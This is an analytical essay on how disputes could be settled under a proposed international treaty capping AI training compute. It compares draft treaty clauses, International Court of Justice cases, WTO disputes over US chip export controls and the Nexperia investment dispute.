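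The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections, is stricter on this point. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

The 15-member council is fairer, because it can rule against a great power and gives smaller states some influence. But the United States and China seem less likely to join it, since the thirteen other governments could outvote them both on whether inspectors entered a military laboratory. The council of two has a better chance of being created, but it could never rule against either country without that country's agreement, and the two have most of the world's AI computing capacity.

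### Complaints against the treaty's own officials

Under a compute treaty, a government would often be in dispute with the officials who run the system. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can order a pause in a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, lasting until it considers the run safe. The state concerned has no right to a hearing. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could lift a pause on one of its own laboratories, but France could not.

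The director-general can also lower the training limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The new limit lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A laboratory partway through a lawful run might have to stop and lose a month, even if the council then refused to extend the change. Nobody outside the system could rule on whether the risk had been real.

Ordinary approvals raise the same problem. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs written consent from both a US inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site. The draft requires them to check that the developer uses only approved techniques, but it does not limit refusals to that ground. If the US inspector refused a French hospital's run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, France could raise a concern about the United States under Article XI, but the United States would help decide whether its own inspector had been right.

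*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is slightly more favorable to applicants. If its agency does not respond to a state's report of a planned run within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, but the state may "appeal excessive delays" to the director, who heads the agency, or to the council that oversees it. This appeal covers only delays, so a state that received a prompt refusal could not use it. Article XI itself has no appeal in either draft.

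In many countries, a company refused a licence can ask a judge to check whether the regulator followed its own rules. Judges under a compute treaty could similarly check whether an inspector had a ground the treaty allows, and whether the director-general had any evidence of a security risk. Neither draft yet gives judges enough detail to do this. Both let officials refuse a run when a state doesn't give them enough access to the data, but neither contains a complete list of grounds.

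### A separate body for disputes

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a different structure. A general convention with shared aims would be followed by protocols (additional agreements) on particular problems. The protocol on safety and security could create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a joint research laboratory. It could also create "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes".

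The governments that made the policy would then not automatically judge complaints about it. But the executive summary describes the mechanism only in those few words. It does not specify whether the adjudicators would be judges, arbitrators or diplomats, or whether a state would have to accept their ruling. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary.

The mechanism would probably be used often. The authors sort AI into tiers of risk. Developers would need a licence to build higher-risk systems, could build very high-risk systems only in the joint international laboratory, and could not build extremely risky ones until there were sufficient safety measures. A government whose leading company had to hand its work to that laboratory would have strong reason to contest the classification. An independent panel could compare the system with the written standards if those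 standards were precise. If they defined a "very high-risk" system only as one that experts considered very high-risk, the panel could do little more than check that the experts had been consulted.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends drawing lessons from the World Trade Organization's rule-based dispute settlement, with its binding arbitration, to design transparent, impartial and enforceable procedures for AI. It does not put this recommendation in the form of a draft clause. Such procedures may be too slow for some AI disputes, because a training run might finish before a panel had met, whereas a tariff dispute can usually wait for a panel to hear both sides.

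### The clauses compared

The table covers complaints by one party against another. For Cass-Beggs and colleagues, it goes by their executive summary.

| Text | Who may complain | Who decides | By what vote | How fast | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | A party in dispute with another | The same parties, who may use the Conference of the Parties | Both must agree on the method | No deadline | Whatever they agree | None |
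| Miotti | A party in dispute with another | The same parties | Both must agree on the method | No deadline | Whatever they agree | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Any party | Executive council, at first the United States and China | Consensus | Acknowledgement in 36 hours and explanation in 5 days; no deadline for the council | More monitoring, limits on AI work, loss of hardware, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation of Protective Actions | None |
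| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Any party | Executive council of 15 | Majority | As in the row above | As in the row above | None, except against slow approval of a training run |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Left open | An "adjudication mechanism" | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |

### Why most drafters left out judges

Scher and colleagues come closest to giving reasons, although they do not explain why they dropped the Chemical Weapons Convention's encouragement to use the International Court of Justice. One of their concerns is speed, which is also why they set short deadlines. Governments can change the agreement faster when fewer of them have to approve it. They also want power over the agreement to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement would work without the United States and China.

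Miotti gives no reason and leaves most of the institutions to later talks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* states that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that they expect governments to negotiate the real text. The draft is an illustration, so not every gap in it should be treated as a deliberate choice.

Speed is a weaker argument for using a council instead of a court than it seems. International courts are often slow, but a treaty can set deadlines for judges, and domestic courts issue emergency orders within hours. Judges and council members would both need time to establish what had happened inside a data centre. The council in these drafts has no deadline, so a complaint could wait longer there than before a standing panel required to rule within a week.

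The political argument is stronger. The United States and China would give up more than any other country, and they are unlikely to let outsiders decide what happens in their most secret laboratories. If drafters insisted on that, they might end up without a treaty.

But this explains only why the United States and China would want a veto over cases against themselves. It doesn't justify denying a tribunal to other states. Even if both kept that veto, independent judges could hear a dispute between India and France over a shipment of chips, or a challenge by Brazil to an order to surrender its hardware. The United States and China might still object, because a ruling for Brazil would overturn a decision they had made together. The arrangement would also be openly unequal, but it would give Brazil a hearing before someone other than the governments that had ruled against it.

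## When can a state be made to answer before an international court?

Brazil could not get that hearing just by asking, because an international court can decide a case against a state only if that state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to decide a given case between given parties. A state can accept it years before any dispute arises, and other states can then sue that state even if it no longer wants to be in court.

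### How states give consent

All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the court. This lets them use the court but does not oblige them to answer a claim there. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) and six other governments, explains how a state can consent to the court's jurisdiction.

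Two states that already have a dispute can send it to the court together by signing a special agreement. This suits neighbours who both want to know where their sea border runs, but a government accused of training a model in secret would have little reason to sign.

A state can also consent by joining a treaty with a dispute clause, which lets one party sue another over the treaty's meaning or application. In 2014, more than 300 treaties gave the court jurisdiction in this way, and about 40 per cent of its cases had reached it under a treaty.

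The broadest form of consent is a general acceptance under Article 36(2) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice. A state accepts the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. About 30 per cent of cases have come to the court this way. Iceland filed a general acceptance on 26 February 2026, bringing the total to 75 states, according to the American Society of International Law's bulletin *International Law in Brief*. That is fewer than two-fifths of UN members.

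A government may consent after another state has sued it. In 2026, Vanuatu filed a claim against France at the International Court of Justice over two uninhabited Pacific islands. France has not accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes in general, so the court announced that it would take no action unless France consented, as Reuters' *Vanuatu Tries to Raise Island Dispute with France to Top UN Court* reports.

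States can attach reservations to a general acceptance, and a state they sue can invoke those reservations against them. If Australia excluded disputes about AI and then sued Japan over a training run, Japan could rely on Australia's exclusion to stop the case.

Reservations can also leave a state's acceptance of jurisdiction with little effect. Since August 2023, Canada has required at least six months' written notice from any state that wants to sue it. It also reserves the right to add new reservations with immediate effect (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database), so it could use those six months to exclude the dispute. In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) calls the change an effective withdrawal. In a dispute over AI, the notice period alone could make a claim pointless, since a hidden cluster could finish an illegal run in under two weeks.

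Neither the United States nor China has a general acceptance in force. The United States made one in 1946 and ended it in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never made one. Both also opted out of the clause in the Genocide Convention that sends disputes to the court. The United States still takes part in the court's work when it wants to influence the law. In March 2026, for example, it filed a declaration of intervention in South Africa's genocide case against Israel (Centre for International Law, Singapore, *ICT Bulletin Issue 5*, 2026).

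A compute treaty would therefore need its own dispute clause. In the FDFA handbook's model, any party to a dispute may take it to the court if negotiation fails. An optional paragraph lets each state declare, when it joins, that this clause does not bind it. A state that does so could neither sue the other parties nor be sued by them.

### Nicaragua v. United States, 1984 to 1986

On 9 April 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its ports and for arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing government. Three days earlier, expecting the case, the United States had announced that its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American states. But its 1946 declaration had promised six months' notice before the acceptance ended, and the court held it to that promise.

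On 10 May the court refused a US request to drop the case and issued provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment (International Court of Justice, 1986). In November 1984 it confirmed that it had jurisdiction. The United States then stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction altogether. Neither step stopped the case, because jurisdiction depends on what both states had accepted when the claimant filed.

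A state that does not appear before the International Court of Justice does not automatically lose. Article 53 of the court's Statute requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law. *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court's summary of its judgment, describes how the judges did this. Nobody had cross-examined Nicaragua's witnesses, so the judges disregarded the witnesses' opinions about facts they did not know directly. The judges treated sworn statements by ministers with great caution, except where a minister had admitted something that hurt his own government's case. They did not accept press reports as proof, but they consulted a US State Department publication that neither side had formally submitted.

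On 27 June 1986, the court found by twelve votes to three that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua and used force against it. It ordered the United States to stop and to make reparation. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses, because it was not convinced that the United States controlled them closely enough. The United States did not comply, and it vetoed enforcement in the Security Council.

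One reservation in the 1946 US declaration did work. It excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty party "affected" by the decision was also in the case. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, which was not in the case but would have been affected by a ruling. The court therefore could not apply the UN Charter or the charter of the Organization of American States. It instead applied customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding, because custom also forbids intervention and the use of force.

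Customary international law has no rule against training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If a reservation kept judges from applying a compute treaty, they could not fall back on custom, and the case would end.

### The South China Sea arbitration, 2013 to 2016

States that join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea accept compulsory procedures for most disputes under it, as Wolters Kluwer's *Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal issues landmark interpretation of UNCLOS* explains. The Philippines and China had both joined, so in January 2013 the Philippines was able to use these procedures to challenge China's claims and island-building in the South China Sea without further consent from China.

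China refused to take part, which its foreign ministry described as a lawful right under the convention, according to the text of the award on Open Casebook. China appointed no arbitrator, but the convention lets the president of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg fill empty seats. China also argued that the dispute was really about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover, but Article 288 lets the arbitral tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction.

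The arbitrators proceeded carefully because China did not take part. *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, reports that they treated a position paper published by China as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on jurisdiction in July 2015. They questioned the Philippines before and during the hearings, appointed their own technical experts, and obtained old survey records from British and French archives to establish what the reefs had looked like before anyone built on them.

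In July 2016, the tribunal ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses much of the South China Sea on Chinese maps. It also found that China had violated the Philippines' rights by building artificial islands in the Philippine exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources. The award was final and binding, but China rejected it.

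During the three and a half years the case took, China built a large artificial island in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone and, the tribunal found, destroyed evidence of the reefs' natural condition. Surveyors had mapped the area long before, but if a laboratory deleted the logs of a training run, there might be no outside record to replace them.

Because the other side had consented in advance, both claimants got a binding ruling that it could not prevent by leaving the case or staying away. But that consent did not get them the other side's documents or make it comply. Later claimants could not use the United States' general acceptance of jurisdiction, because it withdrew that acceptance.

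A government's consent to be sued is probably harder to withdraw when it is part of a treaty the government wants to keep. When the United States ended a free-standing declaration of consent, it gave up little apart from its own right to sue on the same basis. China could escape all future cases only by leaving the law of the sea convention and losing the convention's other benefits, and it has stayed. Drafters of a compute treaty could put the dispute clause in the same agreement that gives members access to chips, so that a government could not drop the clause and keep the access.

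### Opt-outs for military activities

Article 298 of the law of the sea convention also lets a state opt out, by declaration, of compulsory procedures for certain kinds of dispute, including those over military activities and sea boundaries. China had made such a declaration, so the tribunal refused to rule on a confrontation at Second Thomas Shoal between Chinese ships and Philippine marines. It did rule on China's island-building, because China had repeatedly insisted that the work was civilian.

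The same opt-out in a compute treaty could keep some of the most dangerous training runs out of court. Suppose China trained a model above the limit in an army data centre and Japan brought a case. China would call the run a military activity, and the tribunal would probably have to agree. If a private company had trained the model and was selling it to banks, China's argument would be much weaker, even if the army was also a customer. Official statements that the model was commercial would count against China, as its statements about its islands did.

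Most runs would fall between these examples, since armies and businesses use the same chips and often the same models. A government could also arrange a small military contract for every large run and claim the exemption. A narrower opt-out would cover the use of AI in military operations but not training above the limit. Governments would still worry about revealing secrets, but a tribunal could partly address that concern with closed hearings and vetted experts. A clause that let each state decide for itself what counts as military would leave the judges little to review.

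### When the case turns on an absent state

An international court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. This is called the Monetary Gold rule, after a 1954 decision of the International Court of Justice. Germany had taken gold from Rome during the Second World War, and Italy claimed it from France, Britain and the United States as compensation for a wrong it accused Albania of committing. The court could not award Italy the gold without deciding whether Albania had committed the wrong, and Albania had not consented to that.

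A pending case raises a similar difficulty. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024, alleging that German political, financial and military support for Israel was facilitating genocide in Gaza. Israel is not a party to the case, but the judges might have to decide whether it broke the law before they could decide whether Germany helped it do so. Germany objected to the court's jurisdiction, and the court scheduled hearings on the objections for September 2026 (Aydogan, 2026, *International Court of Justice to hear Germany's objections*).

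Under a compute treaty, this rule would mean that a state's opt-out also protected its suppliers. The United States might opt out of the dispute clause, for example, and Japan might then sue the Netherlands for supplying equipment to an American laboratory that broke the training limit. The judges would have to decide whether the American training run was illegal before they could hold the Netherlands responsible for assisting it, and they would probably decline to rule.

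Drafters could avoid much of this problem by giving supplier states duties of their own. If the treaty required the Netherlands to report every shipment and check where the equipment went, the judges could rule on whether it had complied without deciding anything about the laboratory. The rule does not stop a case merely because a ruling might embarrass an absent state.

### Who may sue

The victim of an illegal training run is often hard to identify. If the model never leaves the laboratory, other countries may be unable to prove any damage, even though the run may have endangered all of them. A court that accepted claims only from injured states might therefore be unable to hear the case.

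The Gambia's case against Myanmar shows a way round this. In November 2019, with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, the West African country sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. The Gambia had no direct connection to the crimes. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim, and pointed to Bangladesh, which had received most of the refugees.

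In *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), the International Court of Justice rejected Myanmar's objection that The Gambia needed a special interest to sue. It held that all parties to the convention share an interest in preventing and punishing genocide, so each owes these duties to all the others and any of them may sue. The fact that the alleged crimes had affected Bangladesh did not take away other states' right to act.

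On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that this was the first time the court had held a state responsible for committing genocide. The court ordered Myanmar to make reparation and to report within two years on the steps it had taken. *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, adds that a state may now seek restitution and compensation for the victims even if it suffered no injury itself.

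If a compute treaty followed the model of the Genocide Convention, Kenya could sue over a secret training run in France without proving that the run had harmed any Kenyan. A court might accept this even if the treaty did not say who could sue, because a cap on dangerous training is meant to protect every party. But the Genocide Convention deals with one of the worst crimes in international law, and judges might not treat a limit on computing in the same way. Writing the right to sue into the treaty would be safer. That right need not cover every obligation, because if France failed to deliver chips to India, only India would normally have a reason to sue.

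A state with standing to sue still needs the other state's consent to the court's jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because Myanmar had accepted the convention's dispute clause, but The Gambia could not have used that clause against the United States or China. The case took seven years. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence in 2020, but that Myanmar failed to do so.

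### Advisory opinions

Even when a state cannot be sued, UN bodies can ask the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion on the law. The General Assembly and Security Council may ask about any legal question, and other UN bodies may request opinions with the Assembly's permission. No state has to consent to the request, and no state can veto it in the Assembly.

On 23 July 2025, the court advised that countries must address the "urgent and existential threat" of climate change by cooperating to cut emissions. Legal experts called this a victory for small island and low-lying states, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *In Landmark Opinion, World Court Says Countries Must Address Climate Change Threat* (2025). These states would have struggled to sue the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The request for an opinion also drew in far more governments than a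 lawsuit would have. At the December 2024 hearing, 96 states and 11 international organisations made oral submissions, according to CIL's *The ICT Bulletin Issue 2* (2025).

The Assembly could similarly ask whether states already have a duty to prevent dangerous AI training on their territory. If a compute treaty existed, the Assembly could also ask whether five successive refinements of a model count as one training run. It would be less likely to get an answer on whether China had exceeded the treaty's limit, because the court may refuse to give an opinion that would in effect settle a dispute between two states without the consent of one of them. The court would also lack the records of the laboratory involved.

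Advisory opinions might be more useful in disputes with the treaty's own officials. Only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice, so France could not sue a director-general who had stopped one of its training runs. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its governing bodies to request an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises them. A compute treaty could do the same, and its parties could agree beforehand to treat the opinion as binding. UN members accepted a similar arrangement in 1946 for disputes with the UN over its privileges and immunities.

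### Mediation in Hong Kong

China supports mediation, a gentler method. In 2025 it and more than 30 other countries founded the International Organization for Mediation, based in Hong Kong. A law professor quoted in TRT World's *China establishes new global mediation body in Hong Kong* says the organization can mediate between states, between a state and a foreign citizen or company, and in international commercial disputes.

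The organisation had 41 signatories in May 2026, of which 13 had ratified its convention, according to Xinhua's *IOMed announces landmark maritime dispute settlement at Global Mediation Summit* (2026). The Standard's *IOMed achieves growth in membership and successful mediation cases* later reported 48 signatories and 19 ratifications. The successes it has announced are in commercial disputes, such as one over a chain of ship charters, so they give little idea of how it would handle a security dispute between two governments.

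Mediation could work well when both governments want a deal. If a French supplier had delayed a shipment of chips to India, a mediator might help the two sides agree on a new delivery date and a discount. A state with an illegal training run under way would have no interest in settling, and could keep talking until the run was finished. The United States might hesitate to take a dispute with China to a body that China hosts and helped to found, so a compute treaty would do better to let the parties choose their mediator.

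### What a dispute clause would need

A party can try to block a case at several points, from the first request for talks to its own withdrawal from the treaty. To prevent this, a clause would have to cover each of those points.

| How a party might block the case | What the clause needs | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses consent once the dispute has begun | Every party accepts jurisdiction by joining, with no right to opt out | The law of the sea convention, apart from its opt-outs |
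| It drags out negotiations | A deadline of a few days, after which one party can file alone | The five-day limit for explanations in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| It argues that the claimant suffered no harm | Any party may sue over the training limit | The Gambia v. Myanmar |
| It denies jurisdiction or calls the run military | The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, and any military exemption is narrow | Article 288 of the law of the sea convention, for the first part |
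| It refuses to choose an arbitrator | Judges already in office, or an outside official who fills empty seats | The South China Sea arbitration |
| It stays away | The case continues, but the tribunal must test the claim | Article 53 of the court's Statute |
| It finishes the run or deletes the records first | Binding interim orders within hours or days | The court's provisional measures, though these usually take weeks |
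| It leaves the treaty | Pending cases continue, and members can still sue over what the state did before it left | Nicaragua v. United States, for pending cases |

The United States and China would probably insist on some right to opt out of the tribunal's jurisdiction. Drafters could let states opt out only when they join, and only for named subjects, such as how far inspectors may go inside a military site. The tribunal would keep jurisdiction over the duties to register chips, report training runs and preserve records. A state that opted out of a subject would also lose the right to sue others over it, which would give it a reason to opt out of fewer subjects.

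## Can trade and investment tribunals decide who gets access to AI chips and models?

The United States and China keep most of their disputes away from the International Court of Justice, but both have accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the World Trade Organization (WTO) over trade disputes. Any WTO member can bring a complaint against any other, and the accused government cannot opt out. On 12 December 2022, China used this procedure to challenge US restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The complaint, DS615, is probably the closest any government has come to suing another over access to compute.

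### China's complaint against the chip controls

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department tightened its licensing rules for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The rules also cover some goods that companies in other countries make with US technology.

China relies mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods. Article I requires a government to give exports bound for any WTO member the same advantages it gives similar exports bound for other countries. China objects that US officials presume they should refuse licences for exports to China but approve them for exports to other countries. Article XI bans export limits other than duties and taxes, including limits imposed through licences. Article X requires governments to publish trade rules promptly and apply them impartially, and China says US officials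 told some chip companies to apply for licences before the rule was public. The complaint also cites WTO agreements on investment, patents and services, which are listed in the US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*.

The Article XI claim looks like the stronger of the two main claims, because earlier panels held that a licensing requirement is a restriction if officials are free to refuse the licence. But *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) found no WTO ruling on whether either article forbids export controls adopted for security reasons.

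The United States agreed to talks in January 2023 but said that national security is a political matter "not susceptible to review" at the WTO. It let Taiwan join the talks but refused Russia's request.

The case has made little progress since. China has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, and USTR still listed the dispute as pending in early 2026. After 60 days of talks, China could have asked for a panel, usually three experts appointed for one case, and the United States could not have prevented it. China does not appear to have asked. It may see little point, because the United States could block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges left. A victory could also be awkward for China, because it restricts its own mineral exports on security grounds.

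### The security exception, clause by clause

The American reply relies on Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, which overrides every other duty in the agreement.

| Clause | What a member may do | How it fits chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| XXI(a) | Withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests | The United States could keep its intelligence secret, but the clause does not justify the controls themselves |
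| XXI(b)(i) | Take action it considers necessary for its essential security, relating to nuclear materials | Poorly, since chips are not nuclear materials |
| XXI(b)(ii) | Take such action relating to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment | Best, if the chips are likely to reach an army |
| XXI(b)(iii) | Take such action in time of war or another emergency in international relations | Only if relations are bad enough to count as an emergency |
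| XXI(c) | Carry out its duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace | Only if the Security Council orders the controls |

Governments disagree about how much of the exception the words "which it considers necessary" cover. The United States reads them as covering everything in paragraph (b), which would let each government decide for itself whether the exception applies. Under the narrower reading, a government decides what its security requires, but a panel decides whether there was a war, an emergency or a military supply chain.

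For decades, governments avoided the question or answered it politically. In 1949, Czechoslovakia challenged US export licences that discriminated against Eastern Europe. The GATT had no judges at the time, so the member governments voted, and Czechoslovakia lost by 17 votes to one. It had warned that if the exception covered anything with "war potential", it would cover nearly all peacetime industry. The same argument applies to AI chips, which can train models to read X-rays or to pick military targets.

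### How panels have read the exception

A WTO panel first ruled on Article XXI in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had no power to question a security claim, and the United States, which was not a party to the case, largely agreed.

The panel disagreed with both but still ruled for Russia. It held that it had to check for itself whether there was a war or other emergency, and found that the conflict with Ukraine plainly was one. Russia could decide which of its security interests were at stake and what was necessary to protect them, as long as it acted in good faith and the restrictions were plausibly linked to those interests.

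A 2020 ruling shows that a government can fail even this light test. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar was an emergency. It excused measures that kept Qatari companies from hiring Saudi lawyers to defend their copyrights, but not Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari television. The panel could not see how tolerating piracy protected people from terrorism.

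The United States lost two sets of cases in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it defended as necessary to preserve industries that the armed forces might need. Hong Kong had challenged a rule that its goods must be labelled "China", which the United States defended by pointing to the loss of freedoms in the territory. The panels held that neither situation was an emergency in international relations. The Hong Kong panel said the term required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the rulings did not become binding.

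China filed DS615, its complaint about chip controls, three days after the steel rulings. In those cases, as in the Saudi one, the panels examined the breach before the security defence. A panel that took the same approach in DS615 would have to decide whether the chip controls violate the GATT before deciding whether to excuse them.

### Would it excuse the chip controls?

Jaffe concludes that the case would be surprisingly close. The United States would have little trouble showing that keeping advanced chips from China's armed forces is an essential security interest, or that refusing to sell the chips plausibly serves it. But after the 2022 rulings, it would struggle to prove an emergency, because the two countries still trade heavily and their presidents meet, even though relations are tense.

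The United States would therefore do better to rely on the clause about supplying a military establishment, which doesn't require an emergency. No panel has decided a case on it. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, whose test Jaffe finds persuasive, would ask how likely the goods are to reach an army, how sensitive their military uses are, and whether there is military tension. According to news reports, the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban, including ordinary commercial ones. These reports would help the United States a great deal, because the clause also covers goods that supply an army indirectly.

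China would reply that the controls affect far more than its army. It counts 2,800 items on the US control list, against about 1,800 under the international agreements on sensitive goods. It also quotes the US export-control statute, which names leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a goal. China argues that keeping a commercial lead is not a security interest. In September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its blacklist, then agreed to pause the extension for a year in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. China could also argue that a government does not trade away a restriction it truly considers necessary. The United States could answer that its own armed forces need those minerals, so it accepted one security risk to reduce another.

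A panel would probably excuse the ban on the most powerful chips but object to some of the controls on chipmaking equipment for civilian factories. It would consider whether an army was likely to get the chips, but not the broader question, raised by a compute treaty, of whether the systems trained on them could escape human control.

If the parties to a compute treaty refused to sell chips to a country outside it because they feared what its civilian laboratories might build, the military clause would hardly apply. They would have to rely on Article XX of the GATT, which permits measures necessary to protect human life. Under that article, the panel itself decides whether a measure is necessary. WTO guidance also suggests that joining another treaty does not by itself excuse a trade restriction.

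A WTO waiver would protect members of a compute treaty from complaints by countries outside it. In 2003, WTO members granted one to countries that had agreed to trade rough diamonds only with one another, to keep rebel groups from selling diamonds to pay for wars. But WTO members normally decide by consensus, so an excluded country could object.

### Compensation without a ruling on security

Some trade lawyers have suggested a compromise. A state that lost trade because of another state's security claim could immediately withdraw trade benefits of the same value, and nobody would judge whether the claim was genuine. If the United States refused to sell India $4 billion of chips a year, India could impose tariffs that reduced American exports to India by the same amount. An arbitrator might have to settle the figure, but would not need to see any intelligence.

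The compromise suits governments that will never let a foreign judge assess a threat to them. It also gives them a reason not to exaggerate, since they would lose something each time they made a security claim. WTO rules already allow something similar for safeguards, which are tariffs a government raises to shield an industry from a surge in imports. In 2018, China treated the American metal tariffs as safeguards and retaliated within weeks. A WTO panel ruled in 2023 that China had no right to retaliate because the tariffs were not safeguards. The compromise would therefore need a change to WTO law or a clause in the compute treaty.

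Retaliation works much less well when one side controls something the other cannot buy elsewhere. India's tariffs would make American goods more expensive for Indians without getting India any chips. A small country would be even worse off, because its tariffs would barely affect American exporters. The value of the lost sale is also a poor measure of the damage. A hospital system that cannot get $10 million of chips may lose a diagnostic service worth many times that.

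The opposite problem also arises, because a state that controls a scarce input can do far more harm than it suffered. The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and in autumn 2025 China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factories. Nexperia makes simple chips, such as those that switch a car's lights on and off. They cost very little, but the company supplies about 40 per cent of what the European car industry needs, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, and a missing part can stop a production line. The Dutch government suspended its order seven weeks after signing it, having received assurances that China would lift its restrictions.

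China also responded to the American chip controls of December 2024 by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The later bargain over blacklisted companies suggests that such pressure works. China did not need a tribunal's permission in either case, and it did not try to match the value of its response to its own loss. A rule requiring that match might have restrained China, but only if an arbitrator counted lost car production in Europe as well as the price of the missing chips.

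Drafters of a compute treaty could let a state compensate for a breach with computing time instead of facing tariffs. If the United States refused India the chips, it could owe India an equal amount of computing time in a monitored data centre in a third country. India could then train its medical models without the chips reaching an army. The treaty should also limit which commitments the injured state may suspend in response. India could reasonably raise tariffs, but if it could also shut out inspectors, a dispute over chips would weaken the limits on training.

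### The owner of Nexperia against the Netherlands

A company has to persuade its government to bring a case at the WTO, but under many investment treaties it can sue by itself. In these treaties, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to pay them for any property the government takes, and an arbitral tribunal hears any claim.

Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, is using the treaty between China and the Netherlands. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* describes how the dispute began. On 30 September 2025, after reports that Nexperia would move part of its business to China, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. In October, an Amsterdam court imposed emergency measures at the request of Nexperia's non-Chinese executives, and the Chinese management lost control.

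Wingtech reportedly filed a notice under the treaty that autumn, which started a six-month waiting period. It later announced that it would begin arbitration and seek more than $8 billion, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026). There appears to be no public record of a tribunal being formed.

The treaty is old and has no security exception, so the Netherlands cannot use the defence that the United States uses at the WTO. It would have to plead necessity, which under general international law excuses a breach only if the state faced a grave and imminent peril and had no other way to avert it. The Dutch ministry made this harder by saying it wanted to keep chips available "in an emergency", which implies that there was no emergency yet.

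Even so, Wingtech would have to show a breach, and Wolters Kluwer considers Wingtech's main arguments doubtful. To prove that the Netherlands had in effect expropriated Nexperia, Wingtech would need to show that the minister's order took away most of its control, but as of late 2025 the minister had not used his new powers to block anything. To prove unfair treatment, it would probably need to show that the government had blatantly disregarded its own law, and extending a wartime statute to ordinary car parts may not meet that standard.

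Wingtech is also unlikely to recover the full sum, according to experts cited by Techzine. A tribunal would have to separate the harm done by the minister from the harm done by the court. International law holds a state responsible for its courts too, but arbitrators are much less willing to find a state liable for a judge's ruling than for a minister's decision. Wingtech's net loss for 2025 was 8.7 billion yuan, according to The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure*. The claim is roughly six times that, although one year's loss does not include the value of the company Wingtech says it has lost.

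Wingtech has also sued Nexperia in China, where judges cannot give orders to the Dutch government but can affect Nexperia's Chinese factories. In Amsterdam, Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech for allegedly building a rival supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The Amsterdam court put new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with the company in November 2026, Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports. Chinese and Dutch judges could easily contradict each other, and no higher court can reconcile their rulings.

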